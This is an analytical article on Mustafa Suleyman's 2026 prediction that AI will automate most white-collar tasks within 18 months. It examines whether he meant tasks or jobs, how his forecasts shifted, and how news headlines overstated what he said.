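# Tasks and jobs in the coverage of Mustafa Suleyman's 18-month automation prediction

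## The prediction and the dispute over its meaning

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He said that within 12 to 18 months it would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers do at a computer.

People have read this prediction in two ways. The *tasks claim* is that AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The *jobs claim* is that most or all white-collar jobs will disappear in that time. Many news outlets reported the jobs claim, but in June 2026 Suleyman said he had meant tasks. Nilay Patel, interviewing him for The Verge's podcast Decoder, did not accept that the distinction settled the matter. It seemed to him that if software will do most of a lawyer's tasks, the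 lawyer's job will go too.

Whether automating tasks eliminates jobs depends on how firms and their customers behave. An accountant whose software does most of the bookkeeping might lose her job, or she might keep it and serve twice as many clients.

### Suleyman's position and Microsoft's business

Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, which Google later bought. At Microsoft he first ran consumer products, but his role changed a few months before the prediction. In the June interview, transcribed in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he explained that a new contract with OpenAI in October 2025 left Microsoft free to independently pursue "superintelligence", which usually means AI that far exceeds human performance. Since that contract, he has led the team that trains Microsoft's own models.

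Suleyman's earlier statements about work varied. In January 2024 Fortune (2024) reported his view that AI would replace labor over the long term. In November 2025 Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, wrote that the AI he wanted to build would "support and grow human roles, not take them away", which was an aim rather than a forecast. Two months after the February interview, *The AI Labor Debate*, by Teddy Tawil of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), sorted the main participants in the debate over AI and work into three camps. It placed Suleyman among "the alarmed", with the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. That camp expects AI to substitute for a large part of white-collar labor over roughly a decade. Tawil therefore took Suleyman to be predicting job losses, though over a much longer period than 18 months.

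Microsoft sells the software that office workers use for many of the tasks Suleyman was talking about, such as handling documents, spreadsheets, email and meetings. Its main AI product for them is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside those programs. Two weeks before the interview, Microsoft disclosed that it had 15 million paid Copilot seats, or single-user licenses, among 450 million commercial subscribers, about one in thirty (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). The list price is $30 per user per month, but many customers pay 20 to 40 percent less, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent firm that follows the company. By the end of July the count had passed 30 million (Law, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*), which still left most of the possible sales to be made. At full list price, that many seats would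 bring in about $2.7 billion a quarter, compared with Microsoft's total revenue of $90 billion in the quarter it had just closed.

The company is spending heavily because it expects to make them. It forecasts capital expenditures of about $175 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers and chips, according to *Microsoft's AI chief doesn't believe in trickle-down economics* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It has also put billions into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Microsoft AI CEO*, published by The Decoder, a news site unconnected with the podcast.

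A forecast that AI will soon do most office tasks is also a forecast of demand for what Microsoft sells. Suleyman is in charge of building the models, so his confidence cannot count as independent evidence. He may still be right, as he sees models before the public does, and people with no product to sell have made similar forecasts.

Microsoft's interest in the jobs claim is less clear. The company licenses Copilot per user, so a customer that dismissed half its office staff would need half as many licenses, though it might spend the savings on AI agents that run in Microsoft's cloud. Talk of job losses also provokes opposition to data centers. Patel suggested in June that political pushback had softened the whole industry's language, and Suleyman replied that his own views had not changed. He could have had commercial motives for both his bold statement in February and his milder one in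 June, so motive does not help much in deciding what he meant.

### Timeline

- 11 February 2026: The Financial Times published an interview of Suleyman by its editor, Roula Khalaf (the *February interview*). Futurism gives the day as Wednesday. The newspaper's own post on X the next day, which TechSpot reproduced, referred to "most of the tasks" that professionals do.
- 13 February: Fortune ran an early report, Angelo's *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (2026), with a headline that extended the prediction to all white-collar work.
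- 16 May: Fortune's site carried Angelo's article under a new date. On the same day an entry appeared in an OECD database of AI incidents and hazards, the OECD's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026). Its AI-generated summary begins with tasks and ends with job displacement.
- 22 May: A commentator at the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), remarked that the February prediction was "getting another run" in the press, and took it to be about jobs.
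- 8 June: The Verge released the Decoder episode in which Suleyman said he had meant tasks (the *June interview*). Roth, in *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work*, treated this as a retreat, and so did Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*.
- 6 October: Suleyman cited on X an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would take over only about 5 percent of human work in ten years.
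- 7 December: At a Fortune conference he put the point at which models exceed human performance at 2028 at the latest, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer.’*
- February to August 2027: The 12 to 18 months run out.

The December remark allows for a date later than August 2027, but it does not formally extend the deadline, because exceeding people is harder than matching them on most tasks.

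### Tasks, jobs and an accountant's week

Much of the confusion comes from words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *task* is one unit of work within a job, such as reconciling an account or drafting a contract clause. A *job* is a position that one person holds, and it combines many tasks with responsibility for the result. An *occupation* is all jobs of one type, such as accounting.

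Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week at a small firm that starts using AI tools. The hours are invented, and a real week would include many more tasks.

| Task | Hours before | Who does it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Matching bank records to the ledger | 12 | Software alone |
| Drafting monthly reports | 8 | The accountant, correcting an AI draft |
| Emailing clients about missing invoices | 6 | Software alone |
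| Meeting clients and managers | 8 | The accountant |
| Reviewing the accounts and signing them off | 6 | The accountant |

*Automation* means that a machine does a task a person used to do. In the accountant's week, it covers the matching and the emails, 18 hours out of 40. *Augmentation* means that a person still does the task with a machine's help, as the accountant does with her reports. The two can be hard to tell apart. If she has to check every match the software makes, she is still doing part of the work, and the word "fully" in Suleyman's prediction no longer applies.

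*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If every accountant's week looked like this one, the occupation's exposure would be three tasks in five, which take up 26 of the 40 hours. More than half of her week is therefore exposed, but the software has fully automated less than half of it, whether measured in tasks or hours. The tasks claim would be true of her only if the software also wrote the reports without her.

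High exposure figures are therefore further from Suleyman's prediction than they sound. Tawil cites a study by researchers at OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The study found that GPT-4, together with software others were likely to build around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of more than 46 percent of workers. Tawil treats such estimates as an upper bound on automation. They are not forecasts of job loss, and they count a task that takes a person half as long the same as one that no longer needs a person.

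*Displacement* is a fall in the demand for workers because machines do their tasks. It can happen without a dismissal. For example, the accountant's firm might not replace a colleague who retires. Workers can also be dismissed for other reasons. Angelo notes that Microsoft let 15,000 workers go in 2025 without citing AI as the reason.

### Four steps from capability to job loss

Tawil breaks the case for mass job loss into three premises: AI systems become able to do most white-collar tasks, employers adopt them and lay people off, and too few new jobs appear. The middle premise joins two things that can come apart, since a firm can use AI every day and dismiss nobody. Separating them, and following the hours of work in between, gives four steps from the tasks claim to the jobs claim:

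1. AI can do a task.
2. Firms use it for that task.
3. They need fewer hours of human work.
4. They employ fewer people.

The tasks claim requires the first two steps. A task that AI could do but a person still does is not yet automated. The jobs claim requires all four steps to happen for most white-collar work by August 2027.

Evidence on capability comes from tests in which AI systems attempt professional work and experts grade the results. These tests have to measure reliability as well as average quality. According to Tawil, skeptics argue that people may still have to check all the output of a model that is right 99 percent of the time, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. Even a high score is not evidence that any firm has handed the work over to AI.

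Acemoglu's estimate, which Suleyman cited in October, shows how wide the gap between AI's capability and its use might be. According to *10年内仅5%* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Acemoglu thinks AI could technically automate about 20 percent of work but will automate about 5 percent within ten years, because firms adopt it slowly. He concedes that the number is only an estimate. The report's word for "work", *gongzuo*, can also mean "job", so a reader could easily take the figure as a share of jobs. In a June article on Acemoglu, Lichtenberg (2026) gives it as the share of tasks that AI will profitably automate.

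Suleyman used this estimate to reassure people about employment, but it also counts against the tasks claim. Acemoglu's 5 percent covers the whole economy. Even if all of it fell on office work, it would amount to most office tasks only if office work made up less than a tenth of all paid work. Anyone who accepts the estimate can keep the tasks claim only as a weaker claim about what AI will be able to do, not as a forecast of what firms will do.

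Adoption is slow for mostly mundane reasons. Tawil lists company data stuck in incompatible old systems, unsettled liability for AI mistakes, and licensing rules that limit which professional work software may legally perform. Factories took more than forty years to reorganize around electricity. Telling whether AI is being adopted faster requires records of what people use it for. Sales figures are a poor substitute because they show that a company has paid for a worker's Copilot seat, but not whether she uses it to draft one email a week or to do her reconciliations.

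Suleyman's defense in June relied mainly on claims about working hours. He argued that earlier gains in efficiency had left people busier, and that AI would free them for work that needs judgment. The accountant's 18 hours might go into advising clients, or into checking what the software has done. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) raises a similar possibility, that a flood of AI output could create more coordinating and deciding for people to do. This is plausible, but so is the opposite, and a test of capability can't show which will happen. That requires measuring how long people spend on their work, and how much they produce, before and after a firm adopts the tools.

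Even if accountants spend fewer hours per client, the number who have jobs depends partly on how much more accounting people buy once it gets cheaper. In Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, the columnist holds that tasks are getting easier to automate while jobs are not, and credits Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, with a strong case for that view. Levie, like Suleyman, sells software to offices. Better evidence on how automating tasks affects employment comes from payrolls and hiring records, especially comparisons between occupations with high and low exposure to AI.

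Those records also have a weakness because employment can fall without the earlier steps having happened. A firm may stop hiring because interest rates have risen, or because its managers expect AI to do the work next year and do not want to train people in the meantime. In either case, a drop in the number of junior accountants would not show that software had taken over their tasks.

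## What Suleyman said in February and June 2026

### The February interview

Suleyman and Khalaf spent most of their 21-minute February interview on subjects other than work, including Microsoft's plans to train its own models, medical diagnosis, competition with China and whether AI can be conscious, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the video, *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026). The Financial Times opened its written article with Microsoft's strategy and looser ties to OpenAI, judging by OODA Loop's brief, *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*.

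Sources disagree about whether the interview came out on 11 or 12 February, which changes the 18-month deadline by a day at most. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Issues 18-Month Warning for Office Workers* gives both dates, first as "last Wednesday" (the 11th) and then as the 12th. The 11th is more likely, because Futurism also gives Wednesday. The confusion may come from the video, which Stellar Moments dates to the 12th.

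Suleyman made the prediction when asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to 3DTested's *Microsoft’s AI boss says AI can replace every white-collar job*. He uses that term for AI that is as good as most people at most things. According to Stellar Moments' summary of his answer, he expected AGI to arrive in two stages. "Professional-grade AGI", able to do most of what an ordinary professional does in a day, would arrive in 12 to 18 months. "Organizational AGI", made up of many such systems working together and able to run large institutions, would arrive in two or three years.

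He also returned to a test he had proposed in *The Coming Wave* (2023). To pass it, an AI system would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million by inventing a product and building a business around it. He thought models would manage this in 2026. All of these are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. As 3DTested reports the question, Khalaf did not ask how many people firms would employ.

Suleyman based his optimism mainly on computing power. He told Khalaf that the computation used to train AI had grown a trillionfold in 15 years and would grow another thousandfold in the next three, and that capability had risen steadily with it. A thousandfold in three years is tenfold a year, or about thirtyfold over the 18 months of his prediction. If capability keeps rising with computation, that is a good reason to expect much better models by August 2027, but not to expect that firms will have adopted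 them.

Suleyman gave software engineering as an example of a profession that was already changing. He said many software engineers were using AI for "the vast majority of their code production". Briefly's *Microsoft AI CEO*, a news aggregator's digest of the interview, quotes him as saying that this had moved them to a "meta function of debugging, scrutinizing" and more strategic work. IBTimes UK adds that he said the shift had happened in the previous six months, and that he thought current models could code better than nearly all, perhaps all, human programmers.

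He expected something similar in medicine, according to Stellar Moments. AI would largely solve diagnosis, and doctors would concentrate on giving the right care at the right time and supporting their patients emotionally. In both examples, professionals keep their jobs even though AI takes over what many people would consider the core of the profession.

### The wording of the prediction

The Decoder quotes both sentences of Suleyman's prediction. In the first, he said he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". In the second, he gave a lawyer, an accountant, a project manager and a marketing person as examples of "white-collar work, where you're sitting down at a computer", and said "most of those tasks" would be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months.

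"Human-level performance" is a claim about ability. Suleyman probably meant the level of an ordinary practitioner, since Stellar Moments compares professional-grade AGI to a "regular professional". But "most, if not all" tasks is a very wide range. It would have to include advising a client to settle a lawsuit or deciding that a company's accounts are misleading, as well as the paperwork.

The second sentence covers less work because it leaves out what professionals do away from a computer, and this can change whether the prediction comes true. In the accountant's week described earlier, software takes over 18 of 40 hours, which is less than half. If her eight hours of meetings do not count as computer work, it takes over 18 of 32 hours, which is more than half, but still only two of the four tasks. Suleyman did not say whether he was counting hours or tasks.

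Suleyman also did not say whether "most" applied to each profession separately. If AI took over nearly all of the work in marketing and very little in law, he could be right about white-collar work in general and wrong about lawyers. He gave the four occupations as examples, so the prediction also covers other white-collar workers, such as insurance underwriters and human resources staff.

"Fully automated" is the most demanding part of the prediction because it excludes work that a person still has to check. The engineers in Suleyman's example were still debugging and scrutinizing the code, so their work was not fully automated. Suleyman regarded programming as the field that was ahead, but for his prediction to come true as worded, law and accounting would have to be more automated within 18 months than programming was in February 2026.

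He may have been using "fully automated" loosely, to mean that AI produces the work and a person reviews it. That reading fits his example better and makes the prediction much easier to fulfil. He may also have meant "could be automated", since he was answering a question about capability. But he said "will be", and in the ordinary sense of those words the prediction comes true only if firms are using AI for the tasks by the deadline.

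### The June exchange

In the June interview, law came up before the prediction. Patel, who has a legal background, doubted that progress in coding would carry over to other professions. He argued that a computer can check code by running it, but there is no similar check for a legal filing, and a judge may punish a lawyer who gets one wrong.

Suleyman replied that running without a crash is only part of what makes code good. He said AI had improved at coding even though someone still has to judge whether the code is easy to extend and whether the app is what the customer wanted. He added that AI had also reached human level in conversation, which has no automatic check. When Patel asked how he measured that, Suleyman described the daily briefing his AI assistant compiles from his messages and documents, which he considered better than what his chief of staff can produce.

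This example is weak evidence for a forecast about lawyers. Preparing a briefing for one executive is a single task, and a mistake in it does much less harm than a mistake in a court filing. The example does illustrate the distinction Suleyman was about to draw between tasks and jobs, because he still had a chief of staff after the assistant had outperformed that person at one task.

Patel then read out only the second sentence of the February prediction. He took it to mean that a year later lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people "will not have jobs", and asked whether that was still Suleyman's timeline.

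"I said tasks," Suleyman answered. "So that does not mean jobs." He said that labor economics treats a role as a collection of components, such as sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint. He expected AI to increasingly automate these components, but said the role would not necessarily go away. People would spend less time on "narrow administrative menial tasks" and more on creative work and judgment. He said it was natural to misunderstand him as meaning jobs, and that people had taken his words slightly out of context.

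Patel objected that the sentence was about "white-collar work" and did not mention sub-tasks. He took it to mean that most lawyers would have their jobs fully automated. But when he asked his question again, he asked only whether being a lawyer would "look totally different" on the same timeline. That is a much weaker claim than lawyers having no jobs, and Suleyman could have accepted it without conceding anything.

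Suleyman instead repeated his definition of tasks as the work people do "to get your overall job done", and said that automating most of them would free people for the parts of their jobs that need judgment. He added that the distinction between tasks and jobs was "maybe too nuanced even for the Financial Times". This was unfair, because the newspaper's own post about the interview had referred to tasks.

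He then raised the longer term himself and conceded that it would be "challenging", because AI would automate more and more of "tasks, jobs, roles, activity, and everything that we do". He considered it debatable whether that would take a few years, a decade or 20 years, but not whether it would happen. He was therefore using the distinction between tasks and jobs to defend what he had said about the next 18 months, and he did not expect jobs to be safe indefinitely.

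Patel had now asked about the timeline twice without getting an answer. In his first reply, which began "No, no, no", Suleyman was objecting to the inference about jobs, not giving up the deadline. In his second, he explained what he meant by tasks. He did not repeat or withdraw the 12-to-18-month prediction in either reply.

### Did he predict job losses in February?

Taken literally, Suleyman's prediction was about tasks rather than jobs, since he spoke of "tasks" in both sentences. In June, Patel left out the sentence that begins with "professional tasks", which "those tasks" in the next sentence refers back to. Without it, "those tasks" seems to mean white-collar work as a whole, which is how Patel read it.

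Suleyman's example of software engineers is stronger evidence than the grammar. He said AI already did most of the profession's characteristic work, and he described what the engineers now did all day. Someone who thought that automating tasks eliminates jobs within months would have had to explain why they were still employed.

Suleyman's remarks can still reasonably be read as a prediction of job losses. If software fully handled most of a law firm's computer work, the firm would need less than half as many hours of human work on it, unless it found more for its lawyers to do. Suleyman does not appear to have told Khalaf that firms would find more. He also spoke of "being" a lawyer or an accountant, which describes a job rather than a list of tasks. His forecast that AI would be able to run large institutions within two or three years is hard to reconcile with those institutions keeping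 most of their staff, although that forecast is for 2028 or 2029, after the 18-month prediction's deadline.

His other statements help to settle the matter, because he has said openly that people will lose their jobs to AI, and has predicted that this will happen much later. At Davos in January 2024, he said he feared that AI would eventually displace workers, with serious economic consequences if governments did not regulate it. Fortune reported at the time that he also thought people in the industry were too optimistic about near-term productivity, and that the main effects, including any large job losses, were probably years away.

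He was more specific in November 2025 on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl. "These are labor replacing technologies," he told its host, Marina Mogilko, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025). By 2050 he expected "significant structural disemployment", with a large part of the population struggling to compete with AI for work. He said governments would have to choose between measures such as a shorter working week and higher taxes on capital, because AI was turning intelligence from something workers supply into something companies own.

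He gave 2050 as the date by which one could "certainly" say this, so it is the latest date he thought likely, not his best guess. Even so, to be predicting mass unemployment by August 2027, he would have had to bring that date forward by more than two decades in three months, and he would surely have said so more plainly. More likely, in February he was talking about the work AI would do, not about what would happen to the people who had done it.

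So Suleyman did not make the claim about jobs. But his prediction would threaten many jobs if it came true, he worded it in a way that invited people to draw that conclusion, and he does think the jobs will eventually disappear. Patel was wrong about what Suleyman had said, but had good reason to ask what would follow from it.

### Did he narrow the tasks claim in June?

Suleyman did say "tasks" in February, as his defense in June required. It is less clear whether he was still describing the same tasks in June.

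In February, Suleyman talked about most professional tasks, and possibly all of them. TechSpot reports that he said professional-grade AGI would do almost everything a human professional does. In June, his examples were emails, conversations and slides, and he described the work that AI would take over as rote, manual and time-consuming. He now said "increasingly" digitized and automated instead of "fully automated", and gave no date. He also left judgment, a large part of what clients pay lawyers and accountants for, to people.

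In his defense, examples given in a live interview are not a complete list, and talking to a colleague is hardly menial. He also told Patel that "most of the tasks" meant the work people do to get their job done, which is nearly as broad as his original claim. The emphasis on routine work was not new in June, since TechSpot's account of the February interview describes Microsoft offering clients tools that automate "routine tasks". And he had never said that AI would automate every task. In February, too, he described engineers moving on to strategic work once AI was writing their code.

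Whether Suleyman's second sentence in February agrees with what he said in June depends largely on how much office work is routine. The accountant spends more than half of her computer time matching records and chasing invoices. If most professionals' weeks look like hers, AI could automate most of their computer work without taking over anything that needs much judgment, and the two statements would agree.

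The phrase "most, if not all, professional tasks" in his first sentence cannot mean only the routine ones, because AI would then leave a large and important group of professional tasks to people. Patel did not read that sentence out, so Suleyman never had to explain it. He defended only the narrower half of his prediction, and in milder terms.

Suleyman narrowed his claim between February and June but did not formally withdraw any of it. Reports that he had "walked back" his comments, including Mousicos (2026), *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, and Okemwa's, were right that something had changed. He had changed his description of the tasks, but he had never made a prediction about jobs.

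The change in Suleyman's description does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind. Near the start of the June interview, before Patel brought up the prediction, he said that the next few increases in computing power would probably bring AI level with people on "many, many more tasks", as had just happened in coding. Towards the end he called human-level performance on most tasks "still very far from superintelligence", which he thought was "just around the corner". He is therefore unlikely to have thought AI would get no further than emails and slides. He may have chosen his least alarming examples because Patel had just told him how unpopular AI was.

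### Had his view changed?

When Patel raised the political pushback against AI, Suleyman asked himself whether his views had changed in the previous six months and answered "no". He pointed to *The Coming Wave* as evidence, since he had warned in it about many of the things now happening.

Patel had asked Suleyman about his statements on work. The book gives Suleyman little support on that point, at least as he described it to Patel. The dangers he listed from it were surveillance, concentrated power and wealth, a weakened state, and threats to democracy and to what it means to be a person. He did not mention unemployment. The book does show that he was worried about AI long before the public turned against data centers.

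His record on jobs supports the denial anyway. At Davos, on the podcast and in June, he said AI would displace workers in the long run, though his timeline varied. In June he allowed that it might take only a few years, a more alarming estimate than the 2050 date he had given Mogilko. He would have had no reason to volunteer that if opposition to AI had pushed him into hiding his views on job losses.

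His forecasts about tasks have moved around more.

| Date | What he expected AI to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Perform at human level on most tasks, but not all knowledge tasks | "Quite likely" within five years |
| February 2026 | Perform at human level on most, if not all, professional tasks, and fully automate most of those done at a computer | 12 to 18 months |
| June 2026 | Increasingly automate the smaller components of a role | No date |
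| December 2026 | Exceed human performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge tasks | Likely in 2027, certainly by 2028 |

Suleyman's position changed more before the February prediction than after it. In November 2025 he told Mogilko that human-level performance on most tasks was likely within five years, and stressed that he did not mean all knowledge tasks. Three months later he shortened the timeline to 18 months at most and replaced that exception with "if not all".

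The two dates do not strictly conflict, since anything that happens within 18 months also happens within five years. He had called the five-year forecast "fairly grounded", so he may have given Mogilko a date he felt safe with and Khalaf the date he actually expected. He could also have become more confident because of the rapid change in software engineering, which he said had taken place over the six months before the February interview. But that change had already been under way for about three months when he spoke to Mogilko. Whatever the reason, a forecast that shortens this much in three months does not warrant great confidence. Some of the change in his forecast may predate the six months he was asked about in June, which would make his denial technically correct.

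By December he was a little more cautious. He had changed "most, if not all" to "many, if not most", and Lichtenberg, who reported the event for Fortune, called the new forecast "slightly roomier" than the February one, although the standard was now exceeding people rather than just matching them. Suleyman was also talking about performance again, and the forecast Lichtenberg quotes does not include the words "fully automated", which had caused most of the trouble.

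At the same event in December, he said that AI systems were going to be "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste", but he did not say when. This is difficult to reconcile with what he had told Patel in June, that the work left for people would be the work that needs judgment. If his December remark is right, a lawyer who hands her routine work to AI to focus on the parts that need judgment will find that AI can do those parts too.

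## How news outlets reported the prediction

The Financial Times treated Suleyman's forecast about work as secondary, judging by OODA Loop's brief on the article and the title of the video, which was about "humanist superintelligence". Neowin's *Microsoft aims to reduce dependency on OpenAI* had a similar emphasis. But when the Financial Times promoted the video on X, it highlighted the forecast and referred to "tasks".

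Other outlets based whole articles on that one answer. The Decoder kept the word "tasks" in its headline, as did a longer report that OODA Loop recommended to its readers. Other headlines had replaced the word within a day or two. On 12 February India TV published Nigam's *AI could replace most white-collar jobs in 12-18 months* (2026), and on 13 February Fortune ran Angelo's article under a headline about "all white-collar work".

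Many writers worked from other outlets' reports. Fortune's article drew on the interview, Windows Central's *Microsoft's head of AI says white‑collar jobs could vanish* drew on Fortune's article, and Windows Report's *Microsoft AI CEO Says Most White-Collar Jobs Could Be Automated* drew on Windows Central's. TweakTown's *Microsoft's AI boss says AI could replace all white-collar jobs* lists Business Insider and the video as sources. The Western Journal's *Microsoft AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence Will Do Most White-Collar Work* took its quotation from Business Insider.

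News outlets described the scope of the prediction differently. Fortune wrote "all white-collar work", Windows Central wrote "white-collar jobs" without saying how many, and Windows Report wrote "most white-collar jobs". The wording did not become steadily more extreme with each retelling, and each writer seems to have paraphrased Suleyman independently.

Several outlets kept to the term "work", including TechRadar in *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance*, Slashdot in *Microsoft's AI Chief Says All White-Collar Desk Work Will Be Automated* (2026), and the Irish Examiner in *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months*, a reprint of Angelo's article. Headlines from Tom's Hardware (*Microsoft’s AI boss says AI can replace every white-collar job*), India TV and TweakTown were about jobs. Two outlets went further and wrote about the workers, CXM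 World in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says AI Will Replace White-Collar Workers in 18 Months* and TechFinitive in *Microsoft’s head of AI says office workers will be obsolete by 2026*.

The table compares 14 headlines and the Financial Times' post. The set is hand-picked to show the range of wordings, so it doesn't show how common each one was. A dash means the headline doesn't specify the point.

| Source | What AI takes over | How much | How certain | By when |
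|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, on X | Tasks | Most | Will | 12 to 18 months |
| The Decoder | Tasks | Most | Will | 18 months |
| Report recommended by OODA Loop | Tasks | "Most, if not all" | Will | 18 months |
| TechRadar | Work | Most | Will | 12 to 18 months |
| The Western Journal | Work | Most | Will | Next year |
| Irish Examiner | Work | – | Will | 18 months |
| Slashdot | Desk work | All | Will | 18 months |
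| Angelo | Work | All | – | 18 months |
| Windows Report | Jobs | Most | Could | 18 months |
| Nigam | Jobs | Most | Could | 12 to 18 months |
| Windows Central | Jobs | – | Could | 12 to 18 months |
| TweakTown | Jobs | All | Could | 18 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Jobs | Every one | Can | 18 months |
| CXM World | Workers | – | Will | 18 months |
| TechFinitive | Workers | – | Will | 2026 |

All five headlines about jobs use "can" or "could", although Suleyman said "will". This may be chance in a set this small, but it is also plausible that the outlets chose "could" because it is safer. Reporting that a named executive expects every office job to disappear within 18 months is a serious matter.

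It also makes the headline very hard to refute. If firms have automated few tasks by August 2027, Suleyman's prediction will have been wrong, but TweakTown could still defend its headline by arguing that AI was able to replace people whom firms chose to keep.

### How the wording changed

News outlets often moved from "tasks" to "jobs" through the word "work", which can mean either what people do all day or their employment. Suleyman used the word himself, beginning his second sentence with "white-collar work". Fortune's headline also uses "work", but Angelo asks in the first paragraph what happens when "all those office jobs get automated". The wording in the article's web address is stronger and includes "kill white collar office jobs".

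Some readers also treated the prediction about tasks as one about jobs. Slashdot's headline referred to "desk work", which is close to what Suleyman said. In the discussion below it, one reader posted under the title "no jobs" and asked how people would afford to rent a computer terminal. Another, skeptical reader took Suleyman to mean that AI would replace all white-collar jobs.

The change from "most" to "all" matters because it nearly removes the difference between automating tasks and automating jobs. Suppose software fully automates 21 of the accountant's 40 hours, which is most of her work. She still has 19 hours, which is about half a job, or a whole one if her firm finds more for her to do. If software automates all 40 hours, she has only her responsibility for the result, and few firms would pay a full salary for that.

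The word "all" probably comes from Suleyman's sentence about performance, where he said "most, if not all". In his sentence about automation, he said only "most". The report that OODA Loop recommended combined the two sentences into a claim that AI would automate "most, if not all" white-collar tasks. So even a headline that kept the word "tasks" could overstate the prediction.

Some writers also treated Suleyman's prediction about AI performance as a prediction about replacement. TechRadar quoted him on "human-level performance" in its headline, then said he thinks AI "will replace most white-collar work". Tom's Hardware paired the same quotation with "can replace every white-collar job" in its headline.

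Performing a task as well as a person is the first of the four steps from capability to job loss, and replacing the person is the last. Calculators have been better than accountants at addition for decades, but firms still employ accountants. TechRadar was more careful in its first sentence than in its headline, describing AI as becoming "able to replace" job roles.

Headlines also changed the deadline. Most gave only the 18-month end of Suleyman's 12-to-18-month range, which does him no harm because it gives him the most time. The Western Journal's "by next year" is roughly right for an article written in 2026. TechFinitive's "by 2026" is wrong, because his range starts in February 2027. Anyone who relied on that headline would judge the prediction to have failed before it was due.

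Most of these articles have headlines that conflict with Suleyman's two sentences, which they quote in full. Windows Central prints the quotation, which uses "tasks" twice, and then writes that AI is 18 months away from "fully automating white-collar jobs, leaving professionals without work". TechSpot wrote that AI would replace most white-collar jobs, directly above the Financial Times' post about tasks. IBTimes UK used "daily tasks" in the line under its headline, but its text said that AI would fully automate "most white-collar work". It added that Suleyman had said so "with no caveats worth mentioning", although the word "tasks" was a caveat worth mentioning.

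TechFinitive put one of the least accurate headlines above one of the most careful articles. Its reporter, Nicole Kobie, noticed how much the engineers in Suleyman's example still had to do, and concluded that AI would do "parts of professional work, but not all of it". She pointed out that AI would not be standing up in court or negotiating large mergers, and that project managers have to talk to people to find out what is delaying the work.

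Kobie also looked at Suleyman's forecasting record, which few other reports did. In 2023, Suleyman predicted that hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems produce, would be largely solved by 2025. When the Financial Times asked him about it in February, he stood by the prediction and said hallucinations had been "largely eliminated", though he accepted that some errors remained. If he interprets "fully automated" as loosely in 2027, he and his critics will disagree about whether the 18-month prediction came true.

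It is hard to tell how many readers noticed the wording of the quotations. Under the Tom's Hardware article, which has an accurate quotation in its headline, one commenter summed up the news as AI replacing everyone in 18 months. Another suggested a follow-up interview with Suleyman about how it felt to be unemployed. A handful of commenters is not a representative sample of readers, and some may not have read past the headline, but their comments show that an accurate quotation was not enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

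TweakTown described the prediction as covering all white-collar jobs. It also reported that US Senator Bernie Sanders said the prediction would be an "economic earthquake" if it came true.

### The comparison with Dario Amodei

Many reports put Suleyman's prediction next to one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that was about jobs rather than tasks. TechRadar reported that Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI could take up to half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20 percent within one to five years. Angelo called Suleyman's forecast "another in a series of predictions from AI leaders" and also cited Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, who had said that AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States.

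The comparison is reasonable as background, but the two men predicted different things. Amodei's prediction was about entry-level jobs and allowed up to five years, while Suleyman's was about tasks at every level and allowed at most 18 months. A reader who combines Amodei's subject with Suleyman's deadline will come away with a prediction about jobs within 18 months, which neither man made.

TechSpot combined the two predictions, writing that, according to Suleyman, the jobs would be at risk within 12 to 18 months rather than within the five years Amodei had predicted. This treats Suleyman's February interview as Amodei's forecast with an earlier date. The writer Cal Newport quoted Suleyman's sentence about performance accurately, but introduced it with "Not to be outdone", as if Suleyman were competing with Amodei.

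The Decoder chose its comparisons more evenly. It mentioned both Amodei and Suleyman's boss, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, who expected AI to automate existing cognitive tasks while new, more demanding ones appeared. Its readers therefore knew in February that someone could predict the automation of tasks without predicting mass unemployment. Suleyman explained his own prediction in similar terms in June.

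Amodei's prediction also lost its qualifications. In June, Mousicos wrote in Tech.co's *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026) that Amodei had predicted AI could wipe out "all white-collar jobs". In November, the cryptocurrency news site Brave New Coin published Ishtiaque's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (2026), whose headline leaves out "entry-level", although the article's summary includes it.

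These differences are large. If 20 of every 100 white-collar jobs were entry-level (an invented figure), Amodei's warning would cover up to 10 of the 100 jobs, Ishtiaque's headline 50, and Mousicos's version all of them.

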